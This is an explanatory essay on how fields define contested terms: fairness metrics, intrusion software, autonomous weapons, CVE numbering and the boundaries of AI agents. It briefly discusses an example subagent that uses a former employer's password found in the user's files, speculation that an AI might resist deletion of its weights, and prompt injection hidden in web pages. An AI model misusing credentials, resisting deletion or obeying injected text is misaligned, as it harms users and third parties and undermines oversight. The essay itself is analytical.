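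Some computer scientists have called an algorithm fair if it selects people from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, which software can easily check. Lawyers use this four-fifths rule to find hiring practices that need a closer look, so passing it doesn't make an algorithm lawful. An engineer who passes it by lowering the pass mark of a hiring test for one racial group may break the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bans different cutoff scores based on race.

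A dispute about criminal justice showed that computer scientists' own measures could conflict too. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. The program's maker replied that its labels were about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true, as this invented example shows:

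| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High risk and arrested again | 40 | 16 |
| High risk but not arrested again | 10 | 4 |

In each group, a "high risk" label is correct 80% of the time, and the program gives that label to 80% of the people who are arrested again. But it also gives the label to 20% of the people in group A who are not arrested again (10 of 50), compared with 5% in group B (4 of 80).

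Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the relationship is general:

$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group who are arrested again, $v$ is the share of "high risk" labels that are correct, and $m$ is the share of future arrests that the program misses. If $v$ and $m$ are the same for two groups but $p$ differs, their false alarm rates must differ too, except in special cases such as when the "high risk" labels are never wrong. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

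*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan et al., 2019) uses criminal risk assessments to show how people from different disciplines can confuse one another when they use the word "fairness". Lawyers tend to associate it with protection from discrimination, while researchers in quantitative fields often treat it as a mathematical condition. The paper offers a way to work out which meaning each person has in mind, so that they can find where they actually disagree and perhaps collaborate without resolving those disagreements.

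This could have shown ProPublica and the program's maker that they were measuring different things, but not which measure a court should use. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has reason to care about false alarms. A judge may want "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant. They might also disagree about $p$, because it counts arrests rather than crimes, and police may arrest one group more often for the same behaviour.

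The four-fifths rule has run into a similar conflict over values. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. Employers and regulators could still calculate the ratio, but they had less reason to expect the federal government to act on it.

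## Why did some security definitions fail while others lasted?

Governments have tried to write legal definitions for tools for breaking into computers and for autonomous weapons, both dangerous technologies that depend heavily on software. Both attempts led to years of dispute. Security engineers have shared a list of software flaws since 1999, although they never fully agreed on what counts as a flaw.

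### Spyware and the tools that resemble it

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and related technologies should need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to its lists. The idea came from the UK, which wanted to control malware that governments use to take data from a device or control it, according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. Just Security, a law and policy site, names FinFisher as a typical target of the control. FinFisher's maker sold it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware through weaknesses in software updates.

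The definition has two parts. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. Second, it must either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

FinFisher fits both parts of the definition, but so does a lot of software that protects people. Companies hire penetration testers to find out whether a criminal could get into their networks. To imitate a real attack, the testers' software has to get past the antivirus program and make a computer run outside instructions. The second part excludes very little by itself, since engineers also change a program's execution path when they repair it while it's running.

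The drafters had tried to limit the damage. They required a licence only for the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and for the technology used to develop it, not for the software itself. The digital rights group Access Now thought this separation between the definition and the list of controlled items was one reason people misunderstood the rules. But the critics' fears also had some basis. A researcher who finds a flaw may have to explain to the software's maker exactly how an attacker could use it. That explanation can also help someone develop intrusion software, so sending it abroad might require a licence.

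In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), the computer scientist Sergey Bratus argues that the drafters wanted to judge software by what it can do, to avoid having to judge anyone's intentions, and that this approach doesn't work for software. A centrifuge for enriching uranium has physical features that an ordinary one lacks, but a tester and a thief can use identical code, and the difference is whether the computer's owner agreed to its use.

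Penetration testers, independent researchers and the makers of defensive tools took no part when governments negotiated the definition. The members negotiate in private and don't publish drafts for comment. Many of the people affected had no formal chance to object until May 2015, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published a draft rule to put the definition into effect. Governments had adopted the definition almost a year and a half earlier.

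### Exemptions for people who fix flaws

The draft would have required a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* explains. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Even a conversation between colleagues could have required one, because US law can treat giving technical information to a foreign employee as an export. Japan already had its own version of the controls when it hosted a 2015 hacking contest that paid researchers to find flaws so that manufacturers could repair them. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from the contest because of the legal complications.

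Many critics shared the drafters' aim. In joint comments with other groups, the digital rights organisation EFF (2015) described how repressive governments had used imported surveillance tools to abuse human rights, then asked for a narrower rule that would spare security research and testing. These critics and the drafters wanted to stop the same companies but understood the technical phrases differently. In Carlile's terms, the gap between them was mostly semantic, which made a repair possible.

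The US government dropped its draft and went back to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2016 the members replaced a broad reference to operating intrusion software with "command and control", security engineers' term for directing software on a machine someone has broken into. In 2017, with the vulnerability disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris in the US delegation, they exempted technology exchanged to report and fix flaws or to respond to an attack.

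The United States finally adopted its rule in 2021. It lets exporters send most of these items to most places without a licence, but keeps stricter limits on sales to certain governments. The exemption also doesn't apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer without the computer owner's permission. That condition brought back the question of intent that the 2013 drafters had tried to avoid.

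*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) finds that many difficult problems remained after the exemptions. Still, the control reached some of its intended targets. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher executives with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. So "intrusion software" survived as a legal category once the members added exceptions for what people do with the code, even though it failed as a description of dangerous code.

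### Which weapons are autonomous?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. For years they couldn't agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected twelve definitions from states and international organisations.

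The differences matter for weapons that already exist. Israel's Harpy, for example, can circle over an area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radar without further human input. This is how it would fare under five of the definitions:

| Source | What makes a weapon autonomous | Would the Harpy count? |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2012 | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Yes |
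| Red Cross, 2016 | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| France, 2016 | It has no link at all to the chain of command, and belongs to the future | No |
| UK, 2018 | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" | No |
| China, 2018 | Among other things, nobody can stop it, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations | No |

A government that uses one of the last three definitions can promise not to build autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the British campaign group Article 36, which complained that the UK's promise could sound progressive without limiting the country at all.

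Taddeo and Blanchard offer their own "value-neutral" definition, which separates how independently a weapon operates from how much control people keep over it. The distinction is useful because an officer may be able to call off a weapon that needs no help to find its target. But even a neutral definition would put some countries' weapons in a category that other countries want to ban, so the countries with those weapons would have a reason to reject it.

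### What did "meaningful human control" postpone?

Article 36 had offered a way around this problem in 2013. Governments could require "meaningful human control" over every attack without having to decide which weapons were autonomous. The phrase became popular with states that wanted a ban and with some that didn't. *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* describes it as the basis of whatever consensus existed, but notes that nobody agreed on what it required.

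Supporters of meaningful human control knew that the concept was still undefined. Roff and Moyes (2021) wrote in *Meaningful Human Control* that the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that people still have to define the concept together. They left open how far a person could be from an attack, in distance or in time, and still control it. According to a critical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the answers range from a person with a hand on the trigger to an engineer who programmed part of the targeting years earlier. Almost any weapon would qualify if the engineer's role counted as control.

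The phrase "meaningful human control" let diplomats keep talking and turn to practical safeguards. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this under the draft, states should limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it can attack, and be able to deactivate it in time. An officer can check whether a weapon has a time limit without deciding whether the resulting control is meaningful.

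Governments still disagreed after the expert group adopted its final report in September 2026. Russia then told other governments that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted a treaty to avoid differing national interpretations.

### A definition without a treaty

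Every participating government accepted the definition in the September report. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, resulting in loss of life.

This wording leaves open where a weapon system ends, a question much like where an AI agent ends. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari illustrates the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station wasn't part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording, its status is less clear. In a network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and a launcher somewhere else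 may fire, and all of these can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. States that must review new weapons for legality might then have to review sensors and software that are not weapons themselves.

The group's chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. A United Nations transcript also records him saying that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. The Wassenaar drafters had also hoped to rely on capability. That approach may work better here, because research rarely requires firing missiles at others. But it could still cover a lot of ordinary equipment that is peripheral to a weapon.

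Another boundary was disputed because of the word "lethal". Some delegates objected that death is an effect of a weapon, not a feature of it, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. The same system could destroy an empty truck or kill a driver. The drafters kept the word but wrote that a system can still meet the definition when nobody dies. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier draft wouldn't cover software that only recommends targets to a human, even though it raises some of the same concerns.

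Supporters and opponents of a binding treaty both accepted the definition. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called it "workable and principled" and wanted it as the foundation of a binding treaty. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that the definition was only descriptive, and said the group's work should not lead to a treaty.

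The convention's review conference had to choose between these aims in November 2026. Ninety-eight states supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), but the convention works by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and both the prohibitions and the restrictions were gone.

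The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments had agreed on a definition eleven weeks earlier, so imprecise wording can't be the main reason for the deadlock. They could agree on the definition partly because it didn't yet oblige them to do anything.

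### How does one count software flaws?

In the 1990s, security companies each had their own names for flaws. One notorious flaw was in phf, a small program that came with early web servers. The emergency response centre CERT covered it in advisory CA-96.06, while other organisations used their own names and numbers. If one scanner reported ten flaws on a network and another reported twelve, the customer couldn't easily tell how many were on both lists.

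David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, proposed a common list of vulnerabilities in January 1999. The list, now known as CVE, opened that September with 321 entries. Each entry has a number, a short description and references to further information. The editors deliberately left other matters, such as severity, to other people. Software makers, security companies and government databases often give the same CVE number different severity scores.

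The editors couldn't agree on a definition of "vulnerability". Everyone accepted that it included mistakes that let an attacker directly into a system. But some also wanted to include services such as "finger", which worked as intended but let strangers see who was using a computer. The project changed its name from Common Vulnerability Enumeration to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures so that both kinds of problem could go on the list.

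They still needed rules for counting flaws. Suppose a researcher reports that a program crashes in two different ways. The main test is whether a developer could fix one problem without fixing the other. If so, they count as two flaws and get two numbers; otherwise they count as one.

Further rules cover flaws that appear in several products. If the products share the faulty code, the flaw gets one number. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, has only one, even though it affected a huge number of websites and devices. If several companies independently make the same mistake in their own code, each company's flaw gets its own number. But if the mistake is in a technical standard, so that nobody can follow it safely, the flaw gets only one number.

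An incomplete repair can add to the count. In December 2021 developers released a fix for Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging program, then discovered that attackers could still get through in some configurations. The remaining problem received a second number.

These rules base the count on work that someone has to do, not on how many flaws a program really has, so people with different theories of security can use them. A similar test for the boiler assistant would be whether an engineer could cancel the subagent's access without cancelling the assistant's. If so, the engineer has a practical reason to count two agents. The comparison also suggests counting agents and their faults separately. If the subagent misused the password because of its model's training, one fault might affect thousands of agents.

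People sometimes dispute what CVE counts. In 2023 someone obtained a CVE number for an old bug in curl, a program that transfers data, without telling its developers. The US government's vulnerability database rated the bug's severity 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, protested that it wasn't a security problem. The entry was marked as disputed and the database later lowered the score to 3.3, but everyone could use the same CVE number throughout the argument. Counts also depend on who assigns the numbers. When the Linux kernel's developers began assigning their own in 2024, they issued thousands in the first year, partly because almost any kernel bug might turn out to affect security.

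### Why did the malware list stop?

MITRE tried to repeat this success with the Common Malware Enumeration, or CME, which began in 2005. Antivirus companies had different names for the same viruses and worms, which confused the public during outbreaks. In early 2006 newspapers warned about a worm that had the common identifier CME-24, but that companies called Nyxem, Blackworm, MyWife or Kama Sutra.

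The project stopped issuing identifiers within a few years. MITRE explained that attackers had moved from a few worldwide outbreaks to many smaller, more targeted ones, so the public had less need for common names. Malware was also harder to count than software flaws. A flaw stays in a program's code until a developer changes it, but attackers can produce thousands of slightly different versions of a worm, partly to avoid detection. Analysts had no test as simple as CVE's for deciding whether a new version was a new threat.

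Users also needed CME numbers less than CVE numbers. When a scanner finds a flaw, the customer has to match it to a particular patch from the software's maker. CVE numbers make this possible, and security teams would struggle to do their jobs without them. A customer with a virus can usually let the antivirus program remove it, whatever the company calls it, so antivirus companies could carry on without CME.

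### Is it easier to number things than to define them?

People fight over the wording of a legal definition, as they did over the definition of personal data, because it determines who must get a licence, submit to an inspection or give up a weapon. A CVE number imposes no such duty, so someone who thinks an entry is wrong can keep using the list.

This difference explains much about CVE and the weapons talks, but it doesn't explain CME, which also only numbered individual cases. It also doesn't explain why the Wassenaar members could repair their definition while the weapons talks stalled. Both groups work by consensus and include Russia and the United States, so the voting rule can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that the Wassenaar members gave up almost nothing by exempting bug reports, whereas a weapons treaty could require Russia and the United States to give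 up weapons they want to keep.

CVE numbers can also gain legal force. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline. Only flaws with a CVE number can be listed. CISA could therefore pick individual flaws from the CVE list, which everyone already used, without having to define a dangerous flaw in general and argue about what fell under the definition. This approach wouldn't work as well for exports or weapons, where a regulator usually wants to act before a specific product has caused harm.

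Even a good counting rule needs funding, however. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended it at the last minute for eleven months. Within weeks some members of CVE's board had announced a foundation to take over the programme, the EU had opened its own vulnerability database, and a Luxembourg security centre had started a decentralised numbering system. The EU and Luxembourg systems can cross-refer to CVE numbers. But if CVE closed and each group kept numbering flaws separately, a flaw could again have a different name in every scanner, as phf did.

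## Where do machine learning and security draw the line around an agent?

Machine learning researchers mostly draw an agent's boundary around whatever chooses the actions, while security engineers draw it around whatever holds a particular set of permissions. These boundaries are often the same for one program on one computer, but they can differ when the program copies itself or passes work to another system. Nobody has a rule for counting AI agents that is as simple as the CVE list's rule for counting software flaws.

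### The limit of control

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes it as an exchange between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's *state* and chooses an *action*. It then gets a numerical *reward* and finds itself in a new state. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

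One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans. The state is whether its battery is high or low. The agent can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go back to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery goes flat, because someone then has to rescue the robot.

The book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent can't change at will as outside the agent. The robot's battery is therefore part of the environment, even though the robot carries it, because the agent can decide to recharge but can't simply set the battery to "high". A robot's motors and an animal's muscles are usually outside for the same reason. The calculation of the reward is also outside, even if it happens inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the agent's task. The agent may know exactly how all these things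 work, since the boundary marks the limit of its "absolute control, not of its knowledge".

Under this rule, the boiler assistant and its subagent are two separate agents. The assistant chooses the words of its request but can't choose what the subagent does with them, so the subagent is part of the assistant's environment. The request is part of the state that the subagent faces. Sutton and Barto describe a similar arrangement inside a complicated robot, where one agent makes high-level decisions and another carries them out.

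But the rule works only after someone has chosen a task. A developer could train the assistant and the subagent together, with a single reward for finding the right price, and treat the pair as one agent. Sutton and Barto tell students that a driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, the turning force on the tyres, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these, or whether the choice is free. The line may also move as the agent learns. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control of its surroundings.

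### Does it matter where the line goes?

A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks each image before passing it to its neural network. The shrinking could count as part of the agent or as part of the game. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) points out that many learning algorithms behave the same either way, but that mathematical guarantees about them can differ.

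Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that makes them look the same belongs to the environment, the agent faces only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and its prediction is right. If that step belongs to the agent, the correct predictions are 1 and 0, so the average squared error is 0.25. A standard theorem, which subtracts a penalty for this error, guarantees an average reward of 0.5 in the first case but only 0.5 − 2√0.25, or −0.5, in the second. The second guarantee is useless because the reward never falls below 0. The learner takes the same action and earns the same reward in both cases.

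Jiang's remedy is to prove guarantees from quantities that don't depend on where the line is drawn. Safety researchers could try something similar, such as asking whether any process that the user's request started used the former employer's password. They could answer that without deciding whether the subagent is part of the assistant, which they would have to decide before saying whether "the assistant" used the password.

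Reinforcement learning has no deeper definition of an agent that would settle where to draw the line. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field has concentrated on environments and lacks a standard mathematical model of an agent. In the definitions used by *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), an agent turns the history so far into an action, and an environment turns it into an observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so the mathematics alone can't determine which of two interacting programs is the agent.

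### Degrees of agency

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which could include even a payroll program. In 2025, some researchers responded to such broad definitions by grading agents.

Bent requires an agent, at minimum, to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals over several steps, and keep track of the environment's state. Bent then grades systems that meet these requirements on their interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal complexity, and coherence over time.

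Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left for the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but often stops to ask for advice.

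These scales are useful for describing a system, but someone first has to decide where the system ends. The boiler assistant might ask its user to approve every step while the subagent asks nobody, so the assistant alone would score much lower on autonomy than the pair. Bent also wants an agent's awareness of its environment to persist between interactions. A subagent that answers one request and then stops might not qualify as an agent, even though it logged in to the database.

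Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that anyone measuring agency must first choose a boundary, a set of causes to consider, a way to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for what counts as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Goals are just as flexible, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have the goal of doing so.

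*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But a quantity can depend on a frame and still be a fact. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track. Physicists know how to convert one speed into the other, but Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame for agency or a rule for choosing one.

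### Can statistics find the edge?

Some researchers hope to find an agent's edge in the pattern of causes and effects around it. Their main tool is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Let $V$ stand for the inside, $E$ for the environment and $B$ for the variables between them. $B$ is a Markov blanket if

$$\Pr(V,E\mid B)=\Pr(V\mid B)\,\Pr(E\mid B)$$

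This means that someone who already knows $B$ learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the environment.

Suppose $E$ is whether a shop has a boiler in stock, $B$ is whether its website lists the boiler as in stock, and $V$ is whether the assistant decides to recommend it. The website is right 90% of the time. The assistant recommends the boiler 80% of the time if the website lists it as in stock, and 10% of the time if not. The chance of a recommendation is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%, when the shop has the boiler, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%, when it doesn't. So the decision depends on the stock, but only through the website's text. Whenever the website lists the boiler as in stock, the chance of a recommendation is 80% whether or not the shop has it.

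Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) builds a definition of a living system on this idea. Critch divides the boundary into a passive part, through which the environment affects the system, and an active part, through which the system affects the environment. He calls the inside the *viscera*. Since real boundaries leak, he measures the leaks. *Infiltration* is information that gets in without passing through the passive boundary:

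$$\text{Infiltration}_t=\mathrm{Mut}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

Here $V$ is the viscera, $A$ the active boundary, $P$ the passive boundary, $E$ the environment and $t$ the time step. Mut is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one quantity from another when you already know the quantities after the bar. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak outwards. If both leaks are zero, the separation is perfect.

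If the assistant's memory is part of its viscera, an intruder who edits that memory directly causes infiltration. An intruder who hides instructions in a web page doesn't, because the instructions arrive as ordinary text through the passive boundary. A security engineer would worry about both attacks. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an introduction to Critch's idea, similarly said that it isn't very reassuring to know that an attacker can take control only through the expected route. That introduction is mainly about protecting people from AI, though, not about counting AI agents.

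A clear boundary also isn't enough to make something an agent. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, whose boundary is generally more robust than a living thing's. Critch requires a living system to make decisions that sustain it as a decision-maker, which rules out rocks. That requirement would probably also rule out a subagent that shuts down as soon as it has found a price.

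### What if the agent moves or copies itself?

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski gave a more basic objection, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model of the world has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a grasshopper will jump left or right depending on what it hears. A blanket around the region on the left will contain only grass if the grasshopper jumps right, and a blanket around both regions will always contain some grass as well as the grasshopper. The blanket can't be chosen after the grasshopper lands, because it has to hold for the whole probability model, not just one outcome. The model could include a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but only if someone had already worked out what the grasshopper was.

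Demski later marked the post as no longer endorsed. A respondent had pointed out that the variables in a blanket needn't belong to fixed places. The temperature of the grasshopper's skin is a legitimate variable, even though one has to look in different places to measure it. But Demski thought such variables may no longer fit into a map of causes, which Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. The respondent agreed that the simplest version of the theory lacked an account of where the agent is. So a moving agent can have a blanket, but finding it may require locating the agent first.

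Copying causes a different problem. If the assistant runs in two data centres, each copy has its own inputs and outputs, which suggests two agents. Critch contrasts this with functional decision theory, in which an agent treats every system that runs its decision procedure as itself, wherever that system is. This still requires a line, but between programs instead of in physical space, because someone has to decide how similar two programs must be to count as the same.

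The philosopher Andy Clark welcomes this flexibility in living things. His *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* argues that the Markov property gives an organism neither a unique boundary nor a fixed one. That may be true of minds, but it gives an engineer little guidance on how many sets of login details to issue.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing for agents by changing the world instead of only observing it. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change how it chooses actions (its policy) on learning that those actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

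Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and 25% of the time it ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it chooses left. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, left becomes the better choice. If the mouse switches to left after enough attempts to notice the change, this shows that it was choosing a side in order to get the cheese.

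A thermostat fails this test because it won't adjust if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues consider reinforcement learning training to be an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, which is frozen once training ends.

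The result is hard to apply to the boiler story. The subagent's model has fixed weights, which suggests that the agent is the process that trained it, but a security engineer can't revoke the permissions of a training run that finished last year. But if the user writes that the trade database is out of date, the model may look elsewhere without retraining. One could call this a new policy, or the old policy's response to a new input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism. It shows that one can write essentially the same causal model in two ways, and that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in only one of them.

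Still, the definition has influenced later work, including *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its own definition on it. It also suggests an experiment. Researchers could rerun the price comparison with a database that contains no useful prices and let the subagent discover this. If the subagent then stops using the password, it was probably logging in to get prices. If it keeps logging in, the cause may be a habit from the model's training.

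### Weights, conversation or character?

Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share a single root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but in another sense the whole grove is one organism.

Kulveit thinks it is similarly unclear what counts as an individual AI. It might be a single conversation, the weights behind thousands of conversations, a family of models that keeps its name as the company updates it, or the character that a model plays. The same weights can support both a polite assistant and a sneaky one, and with enough data a company could probably train a different model to play the same assistant. So one can't settle the question by listing these candidates from smallest to largest.

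The boundary could also depend on how models are trained. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a hypothetical in which Claude and GPT, models from rival companies, take turns in a conversation while training treats them as a single player with a shared reward, giving them the same incentive despite their different weights.

An AI that identified with its weights might try to stop anyone from deleting them. One that identified with its character might care more about saving its conversations, so that someone could train another model to continue the character. Kulveit had ChatGPT write a story with roughly this plot. The story doesn't show that any model has such a plan, and Kulveit warns against reading too much into what models do in artificial dilemmas.

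*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites some evidence from Douglas and colleagues that how an AI's identity is framed can influence how it acts and describes itself. If so, a developer who tells the boiler assistant that it is "this conversation" or "every copy of this model" may change the system as well as describe it.

### What can this program reach?

Security engineers need to know what a program can read, what it can change and how to stop it, but they can do much of their work without knowing its goals.

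A *trust boundary* is a line between parts of a system with different levels of trust, so anything that crosses it needs checking. Text from a shop's website crosses one when it enters the assistant's context. The user's instructions are in the same context, and the model may mistake the website's text for them, which is how an attack hidden in a web page works. The trust boundary therefore separates the website's text from the user's instructions, while a reinforcement learning researcher would treat both as part of the state.

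In US government usage, an *authorisation boundary* surrounds everything that an official approves to operate as one system. It excludes separately approved systems, even those the first system depends on. If the assistant's maker needed such an approval, it could include the model, scaffold and memory but leave out the second company's subagent. The boundary depends on who is responsible for approving and maintaining each part, so a change in a contract can move it.

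Under the principle of *least privilege*, each part of a system should have only the access it needs for its job. The price-checking subagent needed a description of the boiler and a list of shops, but not access to the user's files, where it found the password. One way to apply the principle is the object-capability model, in which a program can use something only if another part of the system has given it access. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* connects the computer scientist Mark Miller's work on this model to ideas like Critch's. It divides an agent's boundary into what only that agent can observe and what only it can control, and compares these to read and write permissions.

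*Workload identity* is a way for a running program, or workload, to prove which one it is. A password in a file is easy to copy, so engineers prefer to link the program's identity to a secret key, which the program can use to sign requests without revealing the key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on this called WIMSE. The group's July 2026 minutes describe binding a key to a workload's identity with either a certificate or a signed token.

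### Which copy is asking?

Online services often use a standard called OAuth to let a program act on a user's account without learning the user's password. The service recognises the program, or "client", by a client identifier. *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients* explains that this worked well when a client was a long-lived server set up by hand. Today a client may be many copies that start and stop continuously, often on customers' computers, and create their own subagents. If a copy misbehaves, the client identifier doesn't show which one it was, what key it used or who had authorised it.

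At a June meeting, the IETF's OAuth group discussed whether existing workload identities could solve this. The notes (IETF, 2026) include the question of whether agent identity could "collapse" into WIMSE's identities "and be done", and the idea of giving an instance an identifier separate from its class's.

Two proposals from 2026 try to identify individual running copies of a program. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) describes how a copy could prove its identity to the server that grants access. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds details for AI agents, such as the platform, model and runtime environment, and rules for chains of subagents. Both are one person's drafts, not agreed standards. They also leave some ambiguity about what is being identified, because an "instance" can be a session, a task or a running process,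 and one process may handle many tasks.

In November 2026, participants at IETF 127, a standards meeting in San Francisco, discussed the confusion between a piece of software and its running copies. Flanagan (2026), who attended, describes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups about the assumptions behind client identifiers. She writes that engineers haven't always been precise about whether they are identifying software or a particular instance of it, and asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task.

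She answers that it depends on the purpose, and that the service may not need to identify the agent. Knowing which software is making a request doesn't show whether it has permission, and a service can check that an agent has permission without learning who granted it. For example, the trade database could accept a token that contains no names and lets its holder look up boiler prices until noon.

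If something goes wrong, however, the database's owner may want to block whoever was responsible. What that does depends on what the log identifies:

| What the owner blocks | What stops working |
|---|---|
| The subagent's software | Every copy, including those working for customers who did nothing wrong |
| The running copy | That copy only, so the assistant could start another one |
| The user's permission | Everything that acts for that user, including the assistant |
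| The former employer's account | Everyone who uses that account, including the employer's staff |

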